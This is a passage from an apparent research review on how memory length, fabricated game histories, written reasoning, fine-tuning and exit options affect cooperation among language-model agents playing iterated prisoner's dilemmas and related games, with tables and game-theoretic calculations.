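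The payoffs were T = 2, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −2, each divided by one plus the distance between the two players. Players therefore scored higher near cooperators and lower near defectors.

In the main experiment, each agent also had scores for five personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism, drawn at random around a human average. Hishiki and colleagues ran this version ten times for each memory length and a version without personalities three times.

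| Interactions remembered | Cooperation, with personalities | Neighbours | Cooperation, without personalities | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 17.6 | 96.2% | 15.8 |
| 1 | 26.0% | 3.8 | 83.4% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 13.9% | 2.7 | 75.0% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 7.8% | 2.5 | 50.9% | 7.1 |

Without memory, the agents with personalities gathered in one large, stable cluster of cooperators. With one remembered interaction, clusters formed, defectors invaded them, and the clusters broke up and formed again. With three, the agents scattered and defected. One hundred agents placed at random on this plane would each have about 3.1 neighbours, so agents with an average of 2.5 were more spread out than random placement would leave them.

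With the same memory, Gemini cooperated 26% of the time when agents were given personalities and 83% when they weren't. Hishiki and colleagues think that agents with unfriendly traits started the distrust that then spread. Traits did affect behaviour when agents remembered one interaction, with more agreeable agents cooperating more (a correlation of 0.55) and more neurotic ones cooperating less (−0.23). But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of differences between agents from the effect of mentioning personality at all. Giving every agent the same average scores would have shown whether mentioning personality was enough to make Gemini less cooperative.

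The agents also wrote a sentence or two to explain each decision. Hishiki and colleagues used a standard sentiment classifier to score the tone of the sentences that mentioned the past, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average score fell from +0.60 without memory to −0.24 with three remembered interactions. Counting only the first 30 steps, it fell from +0.49 to −0.09, which the team takes as evidence that the model itself interprets a longer record more negatively. The evidence isn't conclusive, because half of the agents began as defectors and so even the early records contained real defections.

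All of these results come from one model. An earlier version of the study also covered a small Gemma model, but Hishiki and colleagues left those results out of the revision until they can validate them.

### Why no memory was worst in one study and best in the other

In the games that Liu and colleagues ran, an agent with a history length of zero knew nothing about what its partner had done. In the simulation by Hishiki and colleagues, an agent with a memory of zero still saw whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, which is all the information tit-for-tat needs. A memory of zero in the simulation is therefore closer to a history length of one in the games. With the scales matched this way, both studies find that agents cooperate well with about one round of information, and that more information often makes them cooperate less.

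The payoffs and the option of moving widen the difference. In the study by Liu and colleagues, two players who defect against each other still earn something in every round, and neither can leave. In the simulation, two players who defect against each other each lose up to 1 point per step, while an agent without neighbours gets 0, so an agent that expects a neighbour to defect does better by moving away. Moving helps cooperators without memory, because they can see who is defecting now, leave, and settle next to other cooperators. But an agent that remembers old defections may avoid neighbours that have since become cooperative, and if all the agents keep their distance, they cannot rebuild trust.

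Among agents given personalities, cooperation dropped by 64 points when memory increased from zero interactions to one, even though the first remembered interaction adds little information. If a neighbour has stayed close, the agent already sees its current strategy, so the record adds only the latest exchange and the payoff. Seeing a past loss written as a negative number may have affected the model more than the information did.

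### Cutting or editing the record

If a long record of defections keeps agents from cooperating, removing it might lead them to cooperate again. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* with four models from OpenAI and Google. Each model played 20 rounds against a program that always defected. After 14 rounds, the researchers either left the record alone, deleted the opponent's defections from it, or kept only the last three or seven rounds. As a check, they did the same in games where the agents could not see any record.

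The table shows how many percentage points cooperation changed after round 14, compared with the rounds before it.

| Treatment after 14 rounds | Agents that saw the record | Agents that saw no record |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10.02 | −0.69 |
| Opponent's defections deleted | −4.17 | −5.95 |
| Cut to last three rounds | −7.04 | −1.69 |
| Cut to last seven rounds | −9.23 | −4.86 |

The experiment by Monoli and colleagues doesn't establish that cutting the record either helps or harms cooperation. They conclude that erasing the evidence of defection made the collapse worse, but among agents that saw the record, cooperation fell most when the researchers left it alone. The results also vary by chance. The agents in the right-hand column had no record to edit, so the four treatments were identical for them, but their results still differ by more than 5 points.

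Having a record at all made a clearer difference. Agents that could see the record cooperated in the opening round, but their cooperation fell almost to zero after the program defected once. Over the first 14 rounds they cooperated 17% of the time, compared with 34% for agents without a record. Because the program always defected, cooperating less was the better strategy. The experiment is also a poor test of whether cooperation recovers after a defection, because even an agent that had forgotten everything would meet a new defection in the next round.

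Half of the agents also wrote reflections on the game, which stayed in their later prompts. When the researchers deleted the opponent's defections, cooperation fell by 9.33 points among the agents with reflections and by 0.79 among those without. This difference is only suggestive given the chance variation, but a plausible explanation is that some agents' notes still described the opponent as a defector after the deletion. History length, as used so far, therefore covers only part of what a note-keeping agent remembers.

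### People with limited memory

Experiments with people provide a loose comparison. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) varied how much subjects could hold in working memory during repeated prisoner's dilemmas. People cooperated best when their memory was limited. Liu and colleagues cite this as a human precedent for their own result. In their account, people with very long memories get lost in old, noisy detail and hold grudges.

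The curves have a similar shape, but their causes may differ. People forget gradually and keep a rough impression of how a relationship has gone, which can make it easier to forgive. A language model gets every round in its window word for word, so a defection from 79 rounds ago appears in the same format as one from the last round until it leaves the window and disappears completely.

### What predicts the direction

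The length of the record alone is a poor predictor of whether agents cooperate. They usually cooperate more when they have one or two rounds of information about their partner than when they have none. Beyond that, the best predictor of a longer record's effect in Liu and colleagues' results is how often the players already defect when the record is short.

| Cooperation with a 2-round record | Combinations | What happened by 80 rounds |
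|---|---|---|
| At least 95% | 11 | 10 stayed at 95% or more, 1 fell to 85% |
| Below 95% | 17 | All 17 fell |

Even a few defections with a short record were a warning sign that cooperation would fall with a longer one. Three combinations had cooperation rates of 92% or 93% with the short record, but 21%, 13% and 7% with 80 rounds. This pattern was noticed only after the experiment, and the 28 combinations share seven models, so it needs a test on new models. Simple arithmetic makes it plausible, though. If a partner defects at random in 5% of rounds, an agent that sees the last two rounds will see a defection about 10% of the time, while an agent that sees the last 80 will see at least one 98% of the time. If the agent responds to any defection it sees by defecting, it will defect almost always with the longer record.

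The simulation by Hishiki and colleagues fits this explanation. Because the program reversed 3% of strategies at every step, even a population that always chose to cooperate would reach only about 97% cooperation. Without personalities or memory, the agents reached 96.2%, so nearly all their defections were accidental. With a memory of three, these accidental defections kept entering the agents' records, and cooperation fell to about half. With personalities, some agents also chose to defect, and cooperation fell much further.

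Both studies used copies of one model, so neither tested how a long record affects a model that cooperates perfectly with its own copies when it plays with a different, less reliable one. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models' cooperation in repeated play deteriorated drastically when the co-players varied.

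## Why would a longer record reduce cooperation?

At least four explanations are plausible. An old defection stays in the record, so the agent may keep retaliating for it. The agent may also continue whatever pattern fills its prompt, because language models learn by predicting how a text continues. A long prompt may make it reason less well. Finally, writing out its reasoning may lead it to focus on past defections and justify defecting again.

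Liu and colleagues draw on all of these explanations except the third. In their account, a stray defection provokes retaliation, the retaliation stays in the prompt for many rounds, and the accumulating defections make further defection more likely, especially when the model reasons in writing. They tested this account in five ways, and the results make the third explanation unlikely but do much less to distinguish between the other three.

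### What the agents write before they move

The first test counts words from two lists in the agents' written reasoning. One list contains forward-looking terms, such as "future", "reputation" and "forgive", and the other contains terms that suggest caution or a focus on the past, such as "risk", "betray" and "pattern". The forward-looking share is the first count divided by the sum of both. With an 80-round record, this share averaged 0.504 in the ten combinations of model and game that Liu and colleagues classify as immune, and 0.340 in the 18 where cooperation declined.

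This is a correlation, and the lists partly measure the outcome they are supposed to explain. The forward-looking list includes the stems of "maintain cooperation" and "continue cooperation", which an agent is likely to write when it is already cooperating. The other list includes "consistently", and the word counted toward that list even when Llama 4 Scout noted that both players had consistently named the highest price for 80 rounds and chose it again.

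A second count compares defensive words with cooperative ones in five models. As the record grew from two rounds to 80, the change in the frequency of defensive words ranged from −11% to +7%. Cooperative words became rarer in all five models, by 7% in Llama 4 Scout and 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. So the agents wrote less about trust and mutual benefit, rather than more about betrayal. This does not fit well with the idea that they use a long record to justify retaliation.

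Some of the samples suggest how agents get stuck in defection. In round 3 of a trust game, with a two-round record, Gemma 3 12B cooperated after a defection to break the pattern. In round 256 of a game with an 80-round record, it kept defecting because its opponent always defected. Defecting is the right response to an opponent who will defect regardless, but this opponent was another copy of Gemma, which may have been reasoning the same way. GPT-OSS-20B's sample looks more like copying. In round 500 of a public goods game, the model wrote only the last line of the record, followed by its move.

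The drop in tone that Hishiki and colleagues found in their agents' sentences about the past is also hard to interpret. Most of the drop came when agents went from remembering no interactions to remembering one, which lowered the average score to +0.06. But agents with no memory had no past interactions to describe. Hishiki and colleagues presume that these agents used words such as "past" or "before" when discussing their current neighbours, so their scores are a poor baseline for agents with memory. The classifier was also trained on film reviews, and a sentence that reports a defection sounds negative even if the agent goes on to forgive it.

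### Replacing the record with an invented one

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of prompt length by changing what the record contained. In the trust game, they always showed the agents 80 rounds, but only the most recent ones were real. The older ones all showed both players cooperating. The table gives cooperation rates in percent, and its first column shows the results for a two-round record for comparison.

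| Model | 2 real rounds only | 78 invented, 2 real | 40 invented, 40 real | 80 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 51.2 | 84.0 | 10.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 36.3 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.8 | 97.4 | 31.6 | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.0 | 87.9 | 11.6 | 2.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 | 45.4 | 28.5 | 34.8 |

In the clearest result of the five tests, all five models cooperated more with 78 invented rounds and two real ones than with two real rounds alone. A long prompt therefore does not by itself prevent them from cooperating.

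The record was false, but the models responded to it sensibly. Anyone who judges a partner by past behaviour would be more willing to cooperate with someone who seems to have cooperated 78 times, so this result doesn't show that anything is wrong with how the models use the record. To show that a model gives old defections too much weight, researchers would need to find that it still punishes a partner for defections that no longer predict the partner's behaviour.

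The test also cannot separate retaliation from copying. Both players cooperate in the invented rounds, so an agent that reciprocates and an agent that repeats its own earlier moves would both cooperate next. Invented rounds in which the partner cooperated and the agent defected would separate the two.

With 40 invented rounds, most of the models fell back almost to the level of cooperation they showed with none, even though at least half of the record was cooperative. The invented rounds were always the oldest, so the models may have given more weight to recent play, as a sensible player often would. Oddly, Mistral 7B cooperated less with 40 invented cooperative rounds than with an entirely real record.

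As a further control, Liu and colleagues put defections into the invented rounds of a traveler's dilemma, so that both players named the lowest price in some rounds and the highest in others. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3.1% of the time with this mixture, compared with 41.8% when every invented round was cooperative. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 28.8% and 52.4%. Gemma 3 12B and the two Llama models cooperated at least 94% of the time with either record.

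Prompt length may have mattered more for an older model. When Fontana and colleagues showed Llama 2 the last ten rounds of a game against a program that always defected, it settled into steady defection. When they showed it the full record, it began to cooperate again and cooperated completely after round 50, even though the extra rounds showed only more defection by its opponent. The number of rounds shown made no difference to Llama 3 or GPT-3.5. Tewolde and colleagues also found that their newer models' cooperation in repeated games did not depend on how many rounds they were shown, but their games lasted only 15 rounds.

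Tewolde and colleagues report another result that neither reciprocity nor copying explains well. The models they tested cooperated less with agents who had cooperated in the last round than with agents who had no history yet.

### Giving the players records of different lengths

In the third test, one player sees the last two rounds and the other sees the last 80. Both share the same history, so any difference in their behaviour should come from how much of it they can see. In the trust game, the player with the short record cooperated more in all five models that Liu and colleagues tested. The gap was largest for Llama 4 Scout (32% compared with 4%) and smallest for Mistral 7B (41% compared with 31%).

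The trust game has two roles, and defection is a dominant strategy in only one of them. Liu and colleagues report results only for games in which player 1 had the short record and player 2 the long one. If each player also kept the same role throughout, the difference in roles could account for part of the gap.

The public goods game avoids this problem because all three players face the same choice. Liu and colleagues grouped one short-record player with two long-record players. The short-record player contributed much more often with GPT-OSS-20B (38% compared with 5%) and Mistral 7B (71% compared with 49%). The gap was 5 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B and at most 1 point for the two Llama models.

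Liu and colleagues also argue that even one player with a long record spreads distrust through the group. The results for GPT-OSS-20B fit this claim. Its groups contributed 47% of the time when all three players had short records, 28% when one had a long record and 16% when two did. But Llama 4 Scout's contribution rate rose from 83% with no long records to 89% with one and 90% with two, then fell to 46% when all three players had long records.

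### Removing the written reasoning

For the fourth test, Liu and colleagues repeated all 28 combinations with a prompt that asked only for a move, without an explanation. In the trust game with an 80-round record, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round when it answered directly and in 6.9% when it reasoned first. They highlight this game because it had the largest effect for that model. Averaged over all 28 combinations, the difference is smaller:

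| Cooperation rate | No record | 2 rounds | 80 rounds | Fall from 2 to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With written reasoning | 23% | 77% | 50% | 27 points |
| Without it | 52% | 75% | 60% | 15 points |

Nearly half of the decline in cooperation disappeared when the models did not reason in writing. When the models could see 80 rounds, cooperation was higher without written reasoning in 17 combinations, lower in four and the same in seven.

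Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning leads models to treat recorded defections as grounds for retaliation. Another possibility is that models may follow habits when they don't reason, whatever the record contains, and so don't cooperate less as it grows. In the "No record" column, models that reasoned usually defected, which is the better choice when players can't see any past rounds. Without reasoning, they cooperated 97% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. With an 80-round record, Gemma 3 12B named the highest price in every round of the traveler's dilemma and never contributed in the public goods game, which also looks like habit.

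Written reasoning may therefore make a model more responsive to its situation in general, including to defections. In tests by Jung and colleagues, small reasoning models were likewise better than instruction-tuned ones at telling generous opponents from extortionate ones. A game against a program that always defects would help settle the question, because a model that cooperates out of habit would keep cooperating.

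The comparison has two technical weaknesses. OpenAI trained the GPT-OSS models to reason before they answer, so a request not to explain may not have stopped them from reasoning. Consistent with this, the request changed GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation with an 80-round record by less than 6 points in every game. The results without reasoning at a record length of 3 also seem to contain a mistake. Gemma 3 12B's contribution rate in the public goods game is 0% at a length of 2, 79% at 3 and 0% again at 5. With reasoning, its rate at a length of 3 was 71%, and several other models show similar jumps, so some of these runs may have used the wrong prompt. The comparison between 2 and 80 rounds does not depend on the runs at a length of 3.

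Training may also matter. *Coopshift* (2026) compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further, using records of up to two and up to 40 rounds. It reports that the later training makes the decline in cooperation worse. Base models can already continue a pattern in a prompt, so copying alone would not explain that result.

### Training a model to look ahead

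In the last test, Liu and colleagues tried to change how a model reasons. They collected reasoning that six models had written in the public goods game and had Llama 3.3 70B grade 12,000 samples on how forward-looking, coherent and specific about the record each one was. After further filtering, they trained Mistral 7B on 1,751 of the samples by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The table gives cooperation rates in percent before and after this training.

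| Game | 2 rounds, before | 2 rounds, after | 80 rounds, before | 80 rounds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 96.9 | 100.0 | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Public goods game | 74.9 | 99.9 | 50.3 | 99.9 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 25.2 | 71.0 | 16.6 | 95.9 |
| Trust game | 37.8 | 92.1 | 34.8 | 100.0 |

Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation, especially since the model also improved in three games it had not trained on. They selected samples for their style of reasoning, not for the final move. But about 98% of the selected samples ended in cooperation, so the model learned the style and the cooperative move together. They acknowledge that their selection reduces this problem but does not remove it. Training a second model on cooperative moves with a different style of reasoning would have shown how much the style contributed.

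The model may have just learned to answer "A0", which was the cooperative move in both the public goods game and the trust game. That would be enough to cooperate perfectly in both. The traveler's dilemma is a better test, because cooperation there means choosing "A3". The trained model improved a great deal in that game too, although 12% to 25% of runs at some record lengths still ended in a race to the lowest price.

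Mistral 7B was also an unusual choice for testing whether training can prevent the decline in cooperation, because a longer record barely reduced its cooperation in the trust game even before training. The training raised cooperation at every record length, so it seems to have made the model more cooperative in general.

The trained model played only against copies of itself. A model that had learned to cooperate unconditionally would have produced the same results, and any defector could exploit such a model. Piche and colleagues tested their own model for this weakness by training a new learner to exploit it, and the learner failed.

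### Does forgetting work as forgiveness?

Showing agents two rounds instead of 80 usually led to more cooperation between copies of the same model. In theory, agents with a short record can still deter defection if the punishment takes away more points than the defection gained. In the trust game, a partner that keeps the proceeds gains 10 points once and then loses 6 in every round of mutual defection that follows. Two rounds of punishment are enough to deter it if δ is 0.99, but one is not. Two are also enough in the other three games. Agents that punish a defection for two rounds and then start afresh therefore don't need a longer record, provided that neither treats the punishment as a new defection to punish.

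Forgetting is riskier for an agent whose partners remember. The contribution rates in the mixed public goods groups determine what each player earned:

| Points per round | Player with short record | Each player with long record | Each player if all three have long records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.86 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.27 | 1.32 | 1.25 |
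| Llama 4 Scout | 1.44 | 1.45 | 1.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

For GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral 7B, the player with the short record did worse than it would have in a group where everyone had a long one. GPT-OSS-20B's short-record player earned less than the 1 point a round it could have kept by never contributing. For the other three models, the player with the short record lost little or nothing. The right amount to forget probably also depends on the model, since *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* finds marked differences between model families in forgiveness and exploitation across more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models.

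An agent that meets many partners can also forget whole partners. *Optimism brings accurate perception in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) models rule-based agents with room to remember only some of the others. If a partner has cooperated c times and defected d times, the agent estimates the chance that it will cooperate as

(c + 1)/(c + d + 2).

If a partner has defected in all eight meetings, the agent estimates a 1/10 chance that it will cooperate. If the agent forgets this partner, the estimate returns to 1/2, the same as for a stranger. Forgetting gives the partner a fresh start if it has changed, but another chance to exploit the agent if it has not. An agent that forgets cooperators instead will treat reliable partners as strangers. The study compares forgetting defectors and forgetting cooperators with forgetting at random.

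Researchers are studying more selective ways of forgetting, mostly for other purposes. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) stores an agent's memories as a network and removes those that are obsolete or of little use. *FSFM* (2026) considers how forgetting affects an agent's efficiency, memory quality and security. Liu, Kelly and Tsang (2026), in *Forgetting Our Way to Shared Meaning*, study how memory affects whether agents agree on categories, which is a coordination problem, not a social dilemma. For an agent in a social dilemma, the hard part would be deciding which defections are obsolete, because that depends on whether the partner will defect again.

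A summary could shorten a long record while keeping some of its information. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) compared full and summarised histories, among other variations, in repeated games where players choose routes through a network. The models' play depended on how the researchers described the past, and some descriptions led to large departures from equilibrium or to less stable play. In a social dilemma, a summary such as "defected in 30 of 80 rounds" would not show that the partner had cooperated in the last 20. Similarly, the evolved players in Hilbe and colleagues' study gained little from longer memory when they could recall only how often each side had cooperated.

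Agents can also forgive a defection that they still remember. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a test in which two agents each choose a number, and higher numbers are more competitive. Their combined payoff is highest if both choose 3.75, while the single-round equilibrium is for each to choose 5. In round 6, the researchers made one agent choose 5.625, the most profitable one-round reply to 3.75, and the other responded with 5. In the next round, the researchers made the first agent choose only 2.5, and the other went back to 3.75.

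## What changes when agents can leave or refuse to play?

In most of the games so far, an agent that distrusted its partner could defect, but it had to keep playing. The *optional prisoner's dilemma* adds a third move, leaving. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, Song and Han (2025) give both players a fixed exit payoff σ (sigma) if either leaves, with T > R > σ > P > S. Leaving is therefore better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation. The table shows the usual payoffs with an exit payoff of 1.5 added.

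| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **You leave** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

When agents can leave, defection is still the best reply to a cooperator but no longer to a defector, against whom leaving earns more. In every equilibrium of a single round, at least one player leaves and both get 1.5 points, which is more than the 1 point each would get from mutual defection but less than the 2 from mutual cooperation.

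### A cycle that easily breaks

Suppose each player in a large population always makes the same move, and players copy those who earn more.

1. If everyone cooperates, each earns 2. A defector earns 3, so defection spreads.
2. Once nearly everyone defects, each earns about 1. A player who leaves earns 1.5, so leaving spreads.
3. Once nearly everyone leaves, two cooperators who meet earn 2, while two defectors who meet earn only 1. Cooperation can spread again.

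The third step often fails. Whenever the other player stays, a defector earns exactly 1 point more than a cooperator would. If players meet at random, defectors therefore gain ground on cooperators whatever the mix of strategies. Cooperators can come back only if they meet each other before defectors find them.

In *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation*, Shen, Jusup and colleagues (2020) found that when a population mixes randomly and plays single rounds, everyone ends up leaving, even if the exit payoff is tiny. Their version of the game is harder on cooperators because a player who leaves gets the exit payoff while the other player gets nothing.

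Cooperators do better when they have fixed neighbours, since they can form clusters. Shen and colleagues placed players on a grid where each played with four neighbours and sometimes copied a more successful one. Mutual defection paid 0 and mutual cooperation paid 1, so the exit payoff of 1.5 used above would be 0.5 on their scale. The temptation ranged from 1 to 2. When it was above about 1.04, the outcome depended mainly on the exit payoff:

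| Exit payoff | Outcome on the grid |
|---|---|
| 0 or less | Defectors took over |
| Between 0 and about 0.52 | Usually all three types survived by displacing each other in turn |
| Above about 0.52 | Leavers took over |

Cooperators took over only in a small part of the middle range, which for a temptation of 1.4 meant exit payoffs between about 0.49 and 0.52. There, leavers wiped out the defectors while a few cooperators survived and then spread through the grid. With a slightly higher exit payoff, the cooperators died out first. A higher temptation could even help cooperators, because it drove more players to leave, which hurt the defectors. On other kinds of network, large swings sometimes eliminated the leavers and let defectors win, although the payoffs should have favoured leaving.

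Exit can work better when combined with other ways of avoiding defectors. Cardinot, O'Riordan and Griffith (2017), in *The Impact of Coevolution and Abstention on the Emergence of Cooperation*, let players strengthen their links to neighbours with whom they earned more than average and weaken the others. Games over stronger links counted for more. With a temptation of 1.9, defectors took over when players had only adjustable links, and leavers took over when players had only exit. When players had both, cooperators could take over the whole grid.

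Players may also leave only some of the time. *Cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game with probabilistic abstention* (Cardinot, Griffith and colleagues, 2018) simulates cooperators and defectors who each sit out any given game with some probability. This produced more cooperation than either compulsory play or a strict choice between always playing and always leaving. Sitting out some games reduced the cooperators' losses early on, before they had formed clusters. But it also made it harder for cooperators to take over later, so defectors usually survived too.

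### Promising to cooperate, then leaving

Song and Han tested whether a promise could restore cooperation in single rounds between randomly matched players. Before each game, both players could accept a joint commitment, which slightly reduced each player's payoff but did not bind them. A strategy specified whether to accept, which of three actions to take if both accepted, and which of the three to take otherwise, giving 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 strategies.

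The exit option made players somewhat more willing to accept the commitment, but they then tended to leave instead of cooperating. Cooperation fell almost to zero once the commitment had any cost.

Song and Han then added an institution that rewarded players for keeping their commitment. Under a strict rule, it rewarded only committed players who cooperated. With an exit payoff barely above P, a reward of about 0.75 points was enough to turn a mostly defecting population into a mostly cooperative one. Under a flexible rule, the institution rewarded any committed player who did not defect. Players could then accept the commitment, leave the game and collect the reward anyway, and this became more common as the exit payoff rose. But when the exit payoff was high and the reward budget was small, the flexible rule could give the population a higher total payoff than the strict rule, because players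 were free to leave.

### Why exit weakens the threat of punishment

In a repeated game, a player who can leave in every round can always get at least σ per round. The harshest credible punishment therefore leaves a defector with σ instead of P. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects and then leave for ever. The grim-trigger calculation then applies with σ in place of P, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

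δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − σ).

With σ = 1.5, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The next table shows how the threshold depends on the exit payoff. For comparison, cooperating throughout is worth 10 points when δ is 0.8.

| σ | δ needed for cooperation | Points from defecting now, if δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no better than mutual defection) | 0.50 | 7 |
| 1.25 | 0.57 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 9 |
| 1.75 | 0.80 | 10 |
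| 1.9 | 0.91 | 10.6 |

Being able to leave also limits how much an agent loses to a defector. Suppose δ is 0.8 and you cooperate in the first round with someone who always defects. If you have to stay, the best you can do is defect from then on, which gives you 4 points in total. You get 6 if you can leave after the first round.

This protection does not necessarily make opening with cooperation more attractive, because the exit payoff also protects an agent that defects first. Suppose a new partner either always defects or reciprocates, cooperating until you defect. Against the defector, opening with cooperation earns you 1 point less than opening with defection, whether or not exit is possible. Against the reciprocator, it earns you 3 points more without exit but only 1 point more with it. Exit therefore raises the share of reciprocators needed to justify opening with cooperation from a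 quarter to a half.

### Why exit can still help in repeated games

The economist Justin Yifu Lin argued in 1990 that the right to leave a group can discourage free-riding. In his account, which Shen and colleagues retell, Chinese farmers lost that right when communes became compulsory in the late 1950s, so they could no longer leave a collective in which others did not work. Lin thought this contributed to the famine that followed, though other economists dispute his explanation.

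Simulations give some support to the idea that being able to leave can increase cooperation. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022) studied a three-player public goods game in which players could sit out any round and rejoin later. Each player's strategy depended only on how many players had cooperated and how many had defected in the previous round. The population began with everyone defecting and reached a cooperation rate of 93.9%. Under the same conditions, cooperation stayed low in repeated games that players could not sit out and in single-round games that they could.

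The threshold calculation assumed that players could punish forever. Permanent punishment lowers payoffs if defections are sometimes accidental, so a good strategy needs a punishment that ends. But with only two moves and one round of memory, players who use the same deterministic rule can only return to cooperation at once or defect forever after a round in which everyone defected.

The option to leave lets agents punish defection for longer and still return to cooperation. They can all defect in one round, all leave in the next and then cooperate again, because a round in which everyone defected looks different from one in which everyone left. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the most successful strategies punished defection with these two moves, in either order, and returned to cooperation within three rounds of a mistake. These strategies made up 0.78% of the possible deterministic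 strategies but occupied the population more than 96% of the time. Cooperation fell to 71.5% when Chen and colleagues removed them, and to 40.2% when they also removed strategies that differed from them in only one response.

The same idea works with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used here. A defector gains 1 point, then loses 1 point in the round of mutual defection and half a point in the round when both leave. These losses outweigh the gain if the round of mutual defection comes first and δ is at least about 0.73. With the same payoffs, win-stay-lose-shift never quite deters a defector, and all-or-none needs two rounds of memory to do so.

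So exit makes the harshest punishment milder, but lets players with short memories punish for longer. The strategies with exit are stable only if the exit payoff is low enough. In the three-player game, if the common pot multiplies contributions by 1.4, each player gets 0.4 points when all contribute and 0 when none do. The exit payoff must then be at most about 0.27 points.

The option to leave also lets a population escape mutual defection. Shen and colleagues found that in repeated games between randomly matched players, any positive exit payoff makes universal defection unstable. Players leave because leaving pays more than defecting, and once the defectors are gone, reciprocal cooperation pays more than leaving.

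### Leaving to find someone else

Instead of sitting out, an agent that leaves can also look for a new partner. Mor and Rosenschein, in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that a player whose partner uses grim trigger has no reason to cooperate again after defecting once, but she can start afresh if she can find a new partner. They cite Vanberg and Congleton (1992), who called exit the moral choice and found that *Opt-for-Tat*, which responds to defection by leaving, beat tit-for-tat in tournaments like Axelrod's.

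The value of leaving depends on who else is available. Mor and Rosenschein show that an agent does better by leaving an uncooperative partner if some of the other players may be cooperative and it can find a new partner immediately. If all players are perfectly rational and expect each other to defect, a new partner is no better than the old one. They acknowledge that immediate rematching is unrealistic.

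Immediate rematching would help exploiters as well. Suppose everyone else opens with cooperation and leaves after a defection. A player who defects against one new partner after another would get 3 points in every round, compared with 2 for a cooperator. If she had to wait w rounds between partners and earned 1.5 in each, her average would be

(3 + 1.5w)/(1 + w).

This equals 2 when w is 2. Other players who leave therefore deter a patient exploiter only if she must wait more than two rounds for each new partner, or if new partners can find out what she did before.

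### Reinforcement learners that choose their partners

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave Q-learners this kind of information. Before each round, every learner saw the last move of each of the others and chose one of them as a partner. The two then played one round of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each learner's only reward was its own points.

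When the researchers paired learners at random, they quickly learned to defect and never stopped. When learners chose their partners, they went through several stages:

| Training episodes | What the learners did |
|---|---|
| Up to about 2,500 | Chose partners poorly and learned to defect |
| About 2,500 to 5,000 | Learned to choose recent cooperators and exploit them |
| About 5,000 to 15,000 | Began to retaliate against exploiters, while mutual cooperation grew |
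| After about 15,000 | Mostly cooperated, with tit-for-tat as the most common strategy |

At first, partner choice made exploitation easier, because defectors learned to find cooperators. But cooperators also attracted more partners and so played more games. With enough random experimentation, cooperation was rewarded in some of those games, and learners could discover that they did better by treating cooperators and defectors differently. Too little experimentation kept them from learning this, and too much lowered the final level of cooperation.

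Because others could see only a learner's last move, a learner that had just punished a defector looked like a defector itself and attracted fewer partners. Unconditional cooperators didn't have this problem, and during the third stage they earned more than the tit-for-tat players that kept the exploiters in check. A longer record could have shown whom a learner had defected against and why.

These learners could choose a partner but not refuse one, so a cooperator had to play with any defector that picked it. The experiment therefore tests partner choice, not exit. A later study, *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), keeps this rule but has each pair play ten rounds and lets learners choose partners by reputation.

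### Language models that can walk away

A search in October 2026 found no controlled experiment that compared language-model agents with and without an exit option, or with and without a choice of partner. Two studies come close. The agents in the simulation by Hishiki and colleagues could move away from each other, but the researchers varied memory and personality, not the ability to move. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared fixed partners with shuffled ones using five small open models, but the agents did not choose when to change partners. The opponent in the shuffled games also had no memory, so a difference between the two settings could come from the shuffling or the lack of memory.

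With δ at 0.8, patient players can sustain cooperation when σ is 1.25 but not when it is 1.9. An experimenter could test whether this threshold affects models' behaviour by running both versions, along with one that has no exit. The models that Huynh and colleagues tested responded much more to their partners than to the size of the risk, so models might leave after a defection but respond little to what leaving is worth.

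The largest related source of evidence is a negotiation competition modelled on Axelrod's tournaments. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026), 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini (2024). The agents held 180,098 negotiations over the price of a used table or chair, or over the terms of a job or a rental contract.

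Every agent had an exit payoff. In the price negotiations, each agent knew it could buy or sell the item elsewhere at a stated price. In the contract negotiations, an agent got 500 points without a deal and could get up to 3,500 with one. Between 63% and 75% of negotiations ended in a deal, depending on the scenario.

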